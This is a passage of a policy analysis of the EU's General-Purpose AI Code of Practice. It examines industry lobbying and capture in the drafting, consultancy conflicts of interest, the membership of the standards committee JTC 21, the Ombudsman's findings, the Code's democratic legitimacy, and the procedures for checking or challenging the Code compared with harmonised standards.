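The most important difference in the long run is that a company following a standard gets its protection from the statute, which only legislators can change. Much of what a signatory to the Code gets is a promise about enforcement, made in guidelines that the Commission itself describes as not legally binding. The Commission could change its policy next year, for instance if it decided that signatories had abused its trust. That gives it some useful leverage over signatories, but it also makes the Code's protection less secure than a standard's.

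### How much the drafting method adds

Nearly all of the Code's binding force comes from the law behind it. The Code is optional despite its elaborate drafting, while the template for summarising training content, which the AI Office wrote in-house, is mandatory. If a standards committee had written the same Code, and the Commission and the AI Board had found it adequate, companies would face the same duties, fines and incentives to sign.

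The drafting affects how effectively the law binds a particular company, because the threat of fines works better when an inspector can check whether the company has met its duty. Drafters also influence who signs. Most of the large Western developers accepted the text, but Meta did not, and its stated objections were to the text's contents.

Better drafting cannot change what the Act covers, though. If the Commission or the EU's courts conclude that the Act does not cover testing before release, the chapter's measures for that stage will depend on the signatories' goodwill.

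## Industry influence over the drafting

Drafters who need companies to sign a code of practice have to listen to those companies, which also know more about frontier models than anyone else involved. Standards committees depend on the companies too, because company employees can be members. Either method can lead to capture, where the regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

### Telling capture from consultation

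Companies can shape a text in their favor through pressure, for instance by threatening not to sign. They can also use privileged access, by meeting the drafters more often than others do or seeing new versions earlier. Finally, they can benefit when drafters depend on them for information, since a regulator that asks whether a safeguard is feasible may have to rely on the company that would pay for it.

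Such answers can be wrong. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) recalls that Google once said it could not handle removal requests under the EU's right to erasure. It now deletes hundreds of thousands of items a year in response to them. This form of capture is the hardest to detect, because drafters who believe a mistaken claim about feasibility will weaken a rule in good faith, leaving no sign of pressure.

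Drafters who refused to meet companies would probably write rules that fail in practice, and a meeting alone does not amount to capture. To show capture, an investigator needs evidence of who had access, what then changed in the text, and whether the change served the public. Unequal access is unfair, but it does not harm the rules if it changes nothing in them. A change that companies asked for may still serve the public, for example by removing a test that does not work.

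### Who could reach the chairs

In April 2025, while the chairs were still working on the final text, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the Code. It draws on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and several of the insiders are anonymous, but the account of the meetings is detailed enough that the Commission could correct it if it were wrong.

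The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Only model providers received invitations to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up almost half of the reported invitation list.

The other 350 or so organisations had only working group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Sources said the office sometimes avoided controversial questions. During the meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Some had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document they wanted to discuss.

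Sources also told Corporate Europe Observatory that the other participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19 said the organisers told them at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were heavily outnumbered, but the process had no votes, so numbers mattered little compared with the chance to persuade the chairs.

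The Commission rejected the investigation's conclusion. Its spokesperson told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage through the same channels (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about channels holds for written comments, of which the chairs received 336 on the second draft, but it is hard to reconcile with the workshops, which the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists as a key feature of the process.

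One of the law professors who co-wrote the copyright chapter offers a better defence, acknowledging the unequal treatment but arguing that it was justified. Article 56(3) of the Act gives providers a larger role in the drafting than civil society or academia. Providers are the only companies that the duties bind and that can sign the code, and they know best how the technology works and what its limits are. The professor adds that the chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked.

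This is a good reason for holding workshops with providers, but not for withholding the minutes from the other participants. If only the companies know certain facts, outside experts cannot challenge what the companies told the chairs without seeing it. The freedom to ask for a meeting was also less useful to small organisations, which often had one or two people following the whole process.

### The private text

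Ten days before the Code came out, Nemitz and Oueslati alleged that a small number of leading US companies had been getting bilateral meetings and had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. The public had seen no new version since March. A company with the current text could tell the Commission which clause would stop it from signing, while everyone else could only comment on a draft that the chairs had already changed.

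The two writers are well placed to hear of such things. Paul Nemitz was a senior Commission official until he retired that year, and Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society. But in their article they do not name the companies that saw the text or explain how they know, so the charge remains unverified. The chairs cannot easily confirm or deny it because they are bound by confidentiality.

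The professor who co-wrote the copyright chapter says the published text already reflected the "red lines" of all the key actors, because otherwise the signatures and the approval could not have followed within three weeks. This confirms that somebody knew what the companies would accept, but the chairs could have learned these limits from workshops and written comments, without showing anyone a private draft.

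The evidence of pressure is better. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobby paper, and its chief lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that about a week after the two companies' criticism, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The US government was also pressing the Commission.

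Nemitz and Oueslati explain that these threats worked because some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so a company could win concessions by withholding its signature. They thought the Commission was underestimating its position, because it could give the Code general validity even if those companies refused to sign. The Commission no longer has this power, so a threat to refuse the next version may carry more weight.

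### The consultancies

The AI Office also paid outside organizations to help run the process. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to companies the Code would cover. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce its AI assistant, Copilot, in French companies. It gave Wavestone a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, which each pay it €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

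The chairs, by contrast, had to be free of financial interests. The consultants did not write the Code, but according to insiders they organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. With hundreds of submissions and a few weeks between drafts, the chairs may have read some submissions only in summary. Nobody has shown that a consultant left out or softened a comment. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, but may be problematic politically or democratically.

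In June 2025 the two groups complained about Wavestone and Intellera to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest (Kroet, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They said the Commission had not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision.

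An earlier case suggests how one might turn out. In 2020 Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, examined a contract for the asset manager BlackRock to study how banking supervision should take account of environmental and social factors. She concluded that the Commission should have checked more carefully for a conflict of interest before awarding the contract (Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*). BlackRock's task was closer to the substance of policy than organising meetings and summarising comments, so the AI Office has a somewhat better defence.

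### What changed between the drafts

Because the chairs published three drafts, outsiders can compare the changes with what companies had asked for.

| Measure | What companies wanted | What happened | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Google and Microsoft wanted it moved to the optional risks | Optional in the third draft, and not one of the four compulsory risks in the final Code | Close |
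| Copyright checks on datasets from third parties | No duty of "due diligence" | The third draft asked for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | Close |
| Performance indicators | A less burdensome Code in general | Present in the second draft, gone from the third and the final text | In direction only |
| External evaluation | Companies pushed back against it | The final Code requires it, with two exceptions | Weak |

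The campaigners' best evidence is the change in how the drafts classified discrimination. The second draft divided risks into systemic ones, which providers had to assess and mitigate, and "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be moved to the weaker category, and the third draft put it there. The shared wording suggests that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association.

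This does not prove that the chairs acted because of the request, since they could have reached the same result from the Act alone. The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small hiring model can discriminate just as a frontier model can. The AI Office had its own doubts about the chairs' approach, and added a note to the second draft suggesting that its guidelines might be a better place for their account of systemic risk. Against the legal explanation, the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" about the third draft's treatment of such harms.

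Whatever the reason, the public lost some protection. Providers must still look for further systemic risks, but they have much more say over which ones they identify. Civil society groups complained that the third draft left the companies that build products on the models to assess such harms. Legislators have postponed those companies' duties for uses such as hiring, so for now neither set of rules fills the gap.

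The third draft moved several copyright duties closer to what Google and Microsoft wanted. The companies had argued in their lobby papers that the earlier wording would reverse the burden of proof. Besides the change on datasets, the draft replaced a prohibition on infringing uses with a duty to make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of infringing output. These changes hurt authors and publishers, who have commercial interests of their own and often cannot find out whether a developer trained on their works. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the resistance to external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright. The heaviest lobbying may therefore have targeted the copyright chapter, which has the least to do with safety.

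The removal of the performance indicators, which might have given inspectors something definite to check, is harder to interpret. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that it dropped them and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that they should not be expected in the final Code. This made the text lighter, as companies wished, though the lobby papers as reported do not mention indicators. The chairs may also have had a good technical reason. Their drafting principles warned against unnecessary proxy metrics, because a company can improve its score without becoming safer.

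The external evaluation requirement is the best evidence that industry did not get everything it wanted. Companies resisted it, but it became a duty in the final Code. The exceptions favour companies, particularly the one for similarly safe models, since the provider does much of the work of showing that a model qualifies. But drafters captured by industry would have made outside testing voluntary. The members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the Act also said the final text kept the core protections despite intense lobbying.

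The record up to March 2025 supports the limited charge that providers had better access than others, and that at least two changes closely followed their requests and weakened protection for someone else. The campaigners' claim that industry "successfully" weakened the Code is plausible for these changes, but their investigation ends with the third draft, so it does not cover the concessions made in the last four months of drafting.

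### Who sits in JTC 21

Regulated companies' own staff can help draft the standards in the committee, so the companies do not have to lobby the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which also brought the complaint about JTC 21, argues that big technology companies prevail there and that the Commission has failed to ensure a balance of interests (European Ombudsman).

Industry's share of the committee's membership is difficult to check. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no official statistics on how many members come from industry, consultancies, public authorities or civil society. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The best available figure comes from a survey that the committee's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, the survey shows that civil society, public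 authorities, academics and "independents" together account for more than half of the experts.

This figure warrants some caution because an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent. The results are behind a login, so the public cannot see how many experts answered. A headcount also does not show who drafts the clauses and who merely attends.

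Still, public-interest groups have a firmer place in JTC 21 than they had in the Code's provider workshops. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. These groups take part in the meetings where experts discuss the text, and the consensus rule may help them as well as companies, provided the committee treats them as an important interest.

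These groups find it hard to stay involved for years. The EU gives average annual operating grants of €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million for particular projects. This money has to cover standards on every subject, not just AI. A large developer can pay for several experts as an ordinary business expense. The Commission says that EU money offsets most of the costs of taking part, but it also lists the length of the process, its cost and a lack of expertise as continuing obstacles. ECOS seems to follow the AI work without contributing much to the technical discussions.

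Some of the drafting also draws on work at ISO, where the complainant said that small companies, academics and civil society are even less represented. The European Commission (2025) replied that its request to the European bodies contains clear provisions on the use of international work. Commission officials have since found the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, because it has a different objective and rests on a different understanding of risk. A review by officials can therefore stop a text that reflects companies' priorities more than the law's, at least when those priorities differ this fundamentally.

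In its reply, the Commission defended industry's central role on the grounds that drafting needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the result. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude AI providers' staff and deprive the committee of their expertise. The argument for the Code's provider workshops was similar, but this one goes further because it defends letting companies help write the rules, whereas the Code's process let them give their views.

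### What the Ombudswoman found

The current European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the complaint about JTC 21 in September 2025. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the committee, but important questions remained about public access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants.

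The standards bodies' rules keep most of the drafting confidential. Working documents should not be shared outside the participating organisations, and participants who use information from a meeting may not identify other attendees or their employers without consent. In the Commission's view, releasing preparatory papers would harm the bodies' commercial interests.

In a decision on 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to bring in more civil society groups. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).

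The Ombudswoman found no maladministration by the Commission, though she supported much of the complainant's criticism of the secrecy. The finding does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, and the inquiry concerned the Commission, which does not run the committee. Her suggestions also cannot force private bodies to publish anything.

### Which method is easier to capture

For frontier AI, a standards committee would probably be easier to capture. Developers could send their own staff to write the text, keep them there for years, and delay a clause by repeatedly opposing it. The breadth of JTC 21's subject gives it some protection, since a hospital supplier and a maker of recruitment software may want different things. A committee on frontier models would deal with a handful of developers that have much more similar interests and hold most of the evidence.

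The Code's chairs did not work for any of those developers and could overrule them. The process was vulnerable at the end, when the Commission wanted companies to sign. If the Commission cares more about who signs than about what the Code says, a few companies can get concessions from officials that the experts had refused. A standard does not have this problem, because it takes effect without any company's signature. The Code is therefore safer from capture than a standard only as long as the Commission is willing to publish a text that some large developers will refuse to sign, as Meta did.

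Capture is also easier to see in the Code than in a standard. The Code lists its authors, and anyone could compare its second and third drafts with each other and with a leaked lobby paper. Such checks are much harder for a standard when the minutes are confidential and the experts' employers are unknown.

But the AI Office stopped publishing drafts of the Code in March 2025, just before companies allegedly saw the text in private. In the next revision, it could publish each version on the day it shows that version to any company, along with minutes of its meetings with providers. This would take a few days in a process of about a year. Outside experts could then test the companies' claims about feasibility while the drafters can still change the text.

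## Democratic legitimacy of rules written by appointed experts

Thirteen unelected chairs wrote the EU's most detailed rules on frontier AI. That would raise a question of legitimacy even if they had resisted every company that lobbied them. Defenders of expert-drafted codes need to show that this arrangement is acceptable, that reform can fix it, or that standards bodies are no more legitimate.

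### What makes rules legitimate

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, whose work on the EU popularized the distinction, separated two reasons for accepting a rule. Input legitimacy depends on who has a say, directly or through representatives. Output legitimacy depends on whether the results serve the people who live under the rule. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the rule-making process is open and fair and whether those in charge explain their decisions. A parliament that passes a harmful law has input legitimacy but little output legitimacy, while a competent central bank has output legitimacy but little input legitimacy.

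Accountability, a related but separate matter, means that an identifiable person or body must explain the text and face consequences if the explanation is poor.

Output legitimacy matters a great deal for frontier safety, because even a popular rule must prevent harms such as the theft of a dangerous model. Engineers can say how strong the encryption should be, but they have no special authority on whether large-scale discrimination deserves the same compulsory attention as cyberattacks, or on how much risk the public should bear in exchange for a more capable model. According to Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy*, AI governance often favours efficiency and accuracy over participation. When it does, specialists decide such questions by default.

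### How the chairs got the job

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to volunteer as chairs. The Office would choose them for their expertise, their ability to manage a large drafting process, and their independence, meaning they had no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. The criteria did not include balance among countries, disciplines or points of view. Applicants had to declare their interests, but the Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed.

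The chairs were unpaid, though the work took up part of every week for months. This makes it harder to accuse them of writing what a funder wanted, but it also limits the role to people whose employers can spare them, which favours universities and well-funded think tanks.

Most of the chairs came from computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. Most also worked outside the EU, at Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge, universities in Montréal and Ottawa, and a think tank based in the United States and Britain. European voters might wonder why, and one answer is that much of the world's expertise on frontier models is in North America and Britain. Where someone works is also a poor guide to their ties to Europe. Marietje Schaake, for example, was at Stanford when she became chair of the group on governance inside companies, but she is a former Dutch member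 of the European Parliament.

The call described the chairs' main task as synthesising participants' submissions, and it asked participants to look for common ground. In practice, the chairs wrote the text and could overrule most participants. This is more democratic than it sounds, because the participants were self-selected and many came from industry, so a majority of them could easily want something that most Europeans would not.

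The confidentiality declaration that binds the chairs until July 2030 is harder to defend. Some confidentiality helps people speak frankly during a negotiation, but by July 2030 the AI Office should have reviewed the Code twice and Europeans will have elected a new Parliament. Until then, anyone who wants to hold the current Commission responsible for the Code cannot hear freely from the people who wrote it.

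### Participants, governments and Parliament

Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a largely favourable legal commentary, puts the eventual number of stakeholders at more than 1,400. Civil society organisations made up only 11% of participants and industry nearly half, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025). The Partnership, which campaigns for stronger protection of elections, also complains that an ambiguous "other" category makes the balance hard to judge. But participants had no votes, so these shares matter less than access to the chairs.

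The AI Office's rules for taking part in drafting the Code were stricter for civil society than for others. A company could take part if it had taken genuine steps towards operating in the EU, and an academic needed no connection with the EU at all. A civil society organisation had to be present in the EU and show that it represented a wider group that the Code would affect. The Office advised organisations that could not show this to work through one that could. These rules kept the number of participants manageable, but they gave ordinary people little say beyond the opening consultation unless an organisation spoke for them.

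The European AI Office also promised member states "close involvement" throughout, but they mostly received briefings. The timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the AI Board heard about progress on 10 December 2024, nine days before the second draft, and that its subgroup on general-purpose models met the chairs in January. Member states were not ready to contribute much when the drafting began. National supervisory authorities had no influence, probably because none was operating yet.

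The European Parliament had a larger role than the Act gave it. Article 56 does not mention Parliament, but the AI Office consulted it in every drafting round. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) describes a joint working group of two parliamentary committees that followed the Code closely.

In March 2025 Parliament's negotiators on the Act and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states, wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen to object to the third draft of the Code. They complained that it presented mandatory duties, including testing for wide-scale discrimination and the spread of disinformation, as "entirely voluntary" (Fortune, 2025). They called this "dangerous" and "undemocratic", and asked the commissioner to reject the Code if necessary.

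They got part of what they wanted. The final Code mentions democratic processes, but under harmful manipulation, and it does not restore discrimination to the compulsory list. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. The European Partnership for Democracy still found the wording too vague. It wanted a separate risk category for elections and public debate, like the one in the Digital Services Act, and a list of specific threats, such as deepfake messages that discourage people from voting.

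### The case against the chairs' authority

The democratic objection to the Code has three premises.

1. The Code has almost the effect of binding rules.
2. Rules with that effect need an author whom voters or the law have authorised.
3. The Act gave the chairs no authority to write them.

If all three are true, the Code lacks legitimacy however good its contents are.

The claim about binding effect holds only in a weak form, since companies may refuse the Code. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers went further, expecting EU judges to treat the Code as they treat harmonised standards. They have held that these standards form "part of EU law", although companies may ignore them, because the alternatives usually involve more cost and administrative trouble. But Ebers assumed that an approved Code would bring a presumption of conformity,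 which it does not. Still, the Code shapes enforcement and most large Western developers have promised to follow it, which gives it enough influence for its authorship to matter.

The wording of the AI Act supports the claim about the chairs' authority. Article 56, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives independent experts only a supporting role, and under a recital the AI Office consults them. But the Act does not name another author, so the AI Office was filling a gap in the law.

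The objection's weakest premise is that rules need authorised authors. Civil servants draft most legislation, and few people mind, because elected politicians then decide whether to adopt it. An unelected author is a problem only if nobody with a mandate makes a real decision afterwards. The objection therefore depends on what the Commission and the member states did with the text, and on whether the process gave them a fair picture of the choices in it.

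### A process with few rules

Ebers objects more persuasively to the procedure. An EU regulation of 2012 governs how the standards bodies work on harmonised standards. The Code had only Article 56, which specifies who may take part and what the text should cover but almost nothing about how to write it. According to Ebers, the AI Office first planned to draft the Code in private, then responded to criticism with a consultation too large and hurried for careful deliberation. Many of the academics in charge had no legal training or experience of standardisation.

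Ebers's claim that the process had no transparency and no input from Parliament goes too far. The chairs had published three drafts by the time Ebers wrote, and the Commission's timeline shows that Parliament invited the chairs to a meeting on 11 December 2024.

Without procedural rules, the AI Office could depart from its own plan. The call provided for one chair with a central role in keeping the text coherent, but the Office never appointed one, and the working groups produced three chapters in different styles. For a time, participants were unsure whether they could comment again after the third draft. They did get another round, but a small organisation that had saved its limited staff time for the wrong round could not get that time back. Participants who say they never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops could not cite a procedural rule that the Office had broken.

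Flexibility also had benefits, because the extra round gave critics of the third draft a chance to be heard and the Office could consult Parliament without a legal instruction to do so. But a process that depends on officials' goodwill is most likely to fail when they are under pressure, as they were in the last months of drafting.

### Who endorsed the result

The best reply to the objection is that public authorities approved the Code. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Commission and the AI Board assessed it separately and both found it adequate. The Board has one representative from each member state, and Parliament can dismiss the Commission, so both have a link to voters, though a very indirect one. One of the law professors who co-wrote the copyright chapter regards these approvals as the Code's strongest claim to input legitimacy.

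However, the two bodies assessed only whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A Board member who thought the chairs had chosen the wrong compulsory risks could not rewrite the list at that stage. The timing also made a negative assessment harder to give, because the duties took effect the next day and companies would have been left without a recognised way to comply.

The next code will have a weaker endorsement, because the Board will only give an opinion. Removing general validity also took away a possible check by governments. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that a committee of member-state experts could have rejected the Commission's decision by qualified majority. The amendment makes it clearer who is responsible for accepting a code, because the Commission can no longer share the blame with the Board, but it does so by giving elected governments less say.

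Parliament was more divided than the Code's supporters suggest. On 9 July 2025, a day before publication, a cross-party group of members objected to the "last-minute removal" of provisions on public transparency and to weaker rules on assessing and reducing risk (Bertuzzi, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, 2025). A week later Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chaired the working group, called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections" (MLex, *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice*, 2025) and urged every provider to sign it and apply it in full (CADE Project, *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*).

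This acceptance carries some weight because Benifei had also signed the angry letter in March. Anyone who knows what the negotiators meant by systemic risk should be able to judge whether the final text was tolerable. But Parliament as a whole never voted on the Code, and two members cannot accept it on behalf of the other 718.

Publishing the drafts also counts in the Code's favour, because journalists, campaigners and members of Parliament could see in March that discrimination had moved to the optional risks and complain while there was still time to change it. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) goes further, praising the process as transparent and inclusive and calling it a "playbook for democratically making decisions about AI". It also reports the complaints about privileged access and about the speed and technical knowledge needed to keep up.

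The praise is too generous for the last four months, when the public saw no new draft. A playbook also needs an honest account of what went wrong. Chatham House asks the AI Office and the chairs to publish one, covering matters such as how to keep a consultation from becoming overcrowded, which meetings to open, and how to deal with lobbying by very powerful companies. Until 2030, the chairs cannot write such a report freely unless the Office agrees.

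### Nobody in control of the whole text

The professor who co-wrote the copyright chapter identifies a deeper problem in how the Code gained practical effect. The chairs had to write it, companies had to sign it, and the Commission and the Board had to approve it. No actor controlled all three steps, and no formal vote took place. Each could make the others' work useless by refusing to cooperate, so all of them influenced the text before it was final.

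Someone who fears discrimination by AI may struggle to find anyone who will explain why the Code does not make it a compulsory risk. The chairs put their names on the chapter but are not allowed to discuss the details of the drafting. The European Commission presented the Code as the work of others. Its announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), says that the Commission "received" a text developed by 13 independent experts. The AI Office gave those experts legal advice throughout, but outsiders cannot tell which clauses changed as a result. The Board can say that it only checked the Code's coverage, and the companies can say that they only signed it.

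Ordinary EU lawmaking also divides power. The Commission proposes a law, and Parliament and the Council must both agree to it, so none of them controls the outcome alone. But Parliament and the Council vote, usually on the record, and voters can punish the members or governments responsible. Power over the Code was divided without recorded decisions, so the people who shaped a clause could each say someone else was responsible for it.

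The same division probably helped the Code in one respect. Marcelin and Apraxine note that the EU's priorities had shifted towards simplifying rules by the time the chairs were working out the details of the Act. Officials drafting alone could have followed the new priorities and weakened duties the legislature had already adopted. Independent experts were freer to keep to the Act as written, although the negotiators' letter suggests that the chairs did not always do so.

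### Standards bodies under the same test

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, many of which are also private associations. Germany's vote on a European standard therefore represents the position of DIN, a private association, rather than that of the German government. Votes are weighted by population, as in the Council, where governments vote, but no electorate chose the standards bodies' delegates.

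| | The Code | Harmonised standards for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a say | Participants admitted by the AI Office; the chairs decide | Experts from national bodies, which then vote |
| How the process runs | Public drafts, few procedural rules | Detailed procedural rules, mostly confidential work |
| Whether results serve people | Too early to judge, with gaps on discrimination and elections | Too early to judge, since most texts are unfinished |
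| Who can read the result | Anyone, free of charge | Usually those who pay for it |
| Who answers for it | Named chairs who cannot speak freely, and the Commission | Committees whose members the public mostly cannot identify, and the Commission |

Consensus protects participating groups better than the Code's process, in which the chairs could overrule a consumer organisation's objections. But it does not protect groups that are absent. The EU funds four organisations to represent public interests in standardisation, covering consumers, workers, small companies and the environment. None specialises in fundamental rights, which the AI Act is meant to protect.

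Unver seems right to conclude that standardisation lacks direct political accountability and that committees tend to discuss feasibility and market needs at the expense of justice and competing values. Unver also describes the committees as dominated by industry, which is less certain for JTC 21, because the paper gives no membership figures and the Commission's survey found industry in a minority. The claim that participation depends on money and technical knowledge is better supported, and it also applies to the Code.

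On this comparison, an expert-drafted code is no less democratic than a consensus standard. The public could more easily see the Code's text and who wrote it, while the standards bodies have firmer rules. Both rely on the Commission for their connection to voters. This supports the "no worse" defence of codes, but that defence is modest. Standards bodies developed their methods mainly for technical matters such as the dimensions of a plug, and neither method was designed to decide which harms to society a company must take seriously.

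### What reform could repair

The easiest improvement would be for the drafters to publish their reasons. The European Partnership for Democracy found it unclear how the chairs had used civil society's comments, and saw a risk that consultation would become performative. US federal agencies generally have to respond to significant comments when they make rules, and the AI Office could ask its drafters to do the same. A few pages with each draft could set out the main arguments on disputed measures and explain why the drafters accepted or rejected them, without answering each of several hundred submissions. The consultants already summarised comments for the chairs, so part of this work is already done.

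The Office could also appoint a more balanced group, including a lawyer and a fundamental rights specialist for the safety chapter, and publish every declaration of interest. A strict quota for people working in the EU would be a mistake if it excluded those who know frontier models best.

The AI Office used much the same method for its second code, on labelling AI-generated content, but on a smaller scale. Six appointed experts led the drafting, with about 187 participants and three rounds of consultation, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The text now separates measures that the law requires from purely voluntary ones, which helps accountability because readers can see which measures come from legislators and which from the experts' own judgement.

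Drafters could get guidance on questions of value before they start. Unver recommends citizens' panels for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes in which companies test AI systems. Panels might suit frontier codes better, because a randomly selected group could weigh a small chance of catastrophe against widespread discrimination without having to design a test for either. Unver also proposes reserving places on standards committees for public-interest representatives. In a process like the Code's, where nobody votes, reserved places would achieve little unless those representatives had equal access to the drafters.

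A parliamentary veto would increase input legitimacy the most, because elected representatives would have to take a position. The AI Act already gives Parliament and the Council a veto over delegated acts, which the Commission uses to change certain details of the law. Either institution has three months to object and can ask for three more. Legislators could amend Article 56 to treat codes the same way. Members could only accept or reject the whole text, so lobbyists could not use this step to rewrite individual clauses, though they could still threaten to have the text rejected.

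The delay caused by a three-month objection period would depend on when the chairs finished the code. If they had finished on 2 May 2025, as the Act required, the period would have ended on 2 August, the day the duties took effect. The text arrived on 10 July, so companies would have waited until October for a code they could rely on.

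## Who can check or challenge the text

No parliament can veto the Code or a harmonised standard today, but harmonised standards have recognised procedures for checks before they gain legal effect, objections afterwards, and challenges in court. The Code had one check before adoption and has very few now.

### Checks before adoption

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, requires the Commission to check a finished standard against the original request, together with the body that wrote it. The Commission can then refuse to publish the standard's reference, or publish it with a restriction that withholds the presumption of conformity from a defective clause but not from the rest of the standard.

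The equivalent check for the Code was the adequacy assessment, which tested whether the text covered a list of duties and so would mainly catch omissions. A safety chapter that ignored cybersecurity should have failed, because Article 55 requires it, but one that went beyond the Act's requirements could still have passed. The test for standards also mainly catches omissions, but a standard's annex links its clauses to legal requirements, which makes a clause with no basis in the law easier to spot.

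### What "approved" meant

The Act refers to an "approved" code of practice, but Article 56(6) originally contained two procedures that might count as approval. In one, the AI Office and the Board assessed the code as adequate. In the other, the Commission could "approve" it through an implementing act (a binding decision on how to carry out a law) and give it general validity.

The Commission was inconsistent about when adherence to the Code became a means of demonstrating compliance. In its FAQ on the Code, it suggested that the text first needed its approval by implementing act. In its guidelines, published eight days after the Code, it said that a favourable adequacy assessment was enough. One of the law professors who co-wrote the copyright chapter prefers the second reading, partly because EU data protection law also separates approving a code from giving it general validity.

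The Commission never adopted an implementing act to approve the code, so if approval had required one, the companies that signed in summer 2025 would have had no approved code to rely on. The amendment of July 2026 removed the option of approval by implementing act, the form that opponents could most easily have challenged in court. An adequacy finding is now the only official decision that can give a code legal effect.

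### Objections after adoption

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard on the grounds that it does not entirely satisfy the requirements it should cover. The objector must explain the problem in detail. The Commission consults a committee of national representatives and then decides whether to keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it. Withdrawal ends the presumption of conformity, but the standards body may still sell the document.

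Companies and campaigners have no right to use this procedure, and governments that use it may lose. Germany objected under a similar procedure to standards for construction products, including wood flooring and indoor sports surfaces, because it thought the standards did not deal adequately with dangerous substances. The Commission did not grant Germany's request, and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in December 2020. Still, the procedure obliges the Commission to decide on a government's specific objections to a text.

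The Act provides no such procedure for codes. The AI Office must monitor whether a code achieves its objectives, and member states can raise a problem in the AI Board. But nobody outside the Commission can force it to reconsider an adequacy finding or give a reasoned decision on a disputed clause.

### Two court rulings on standards

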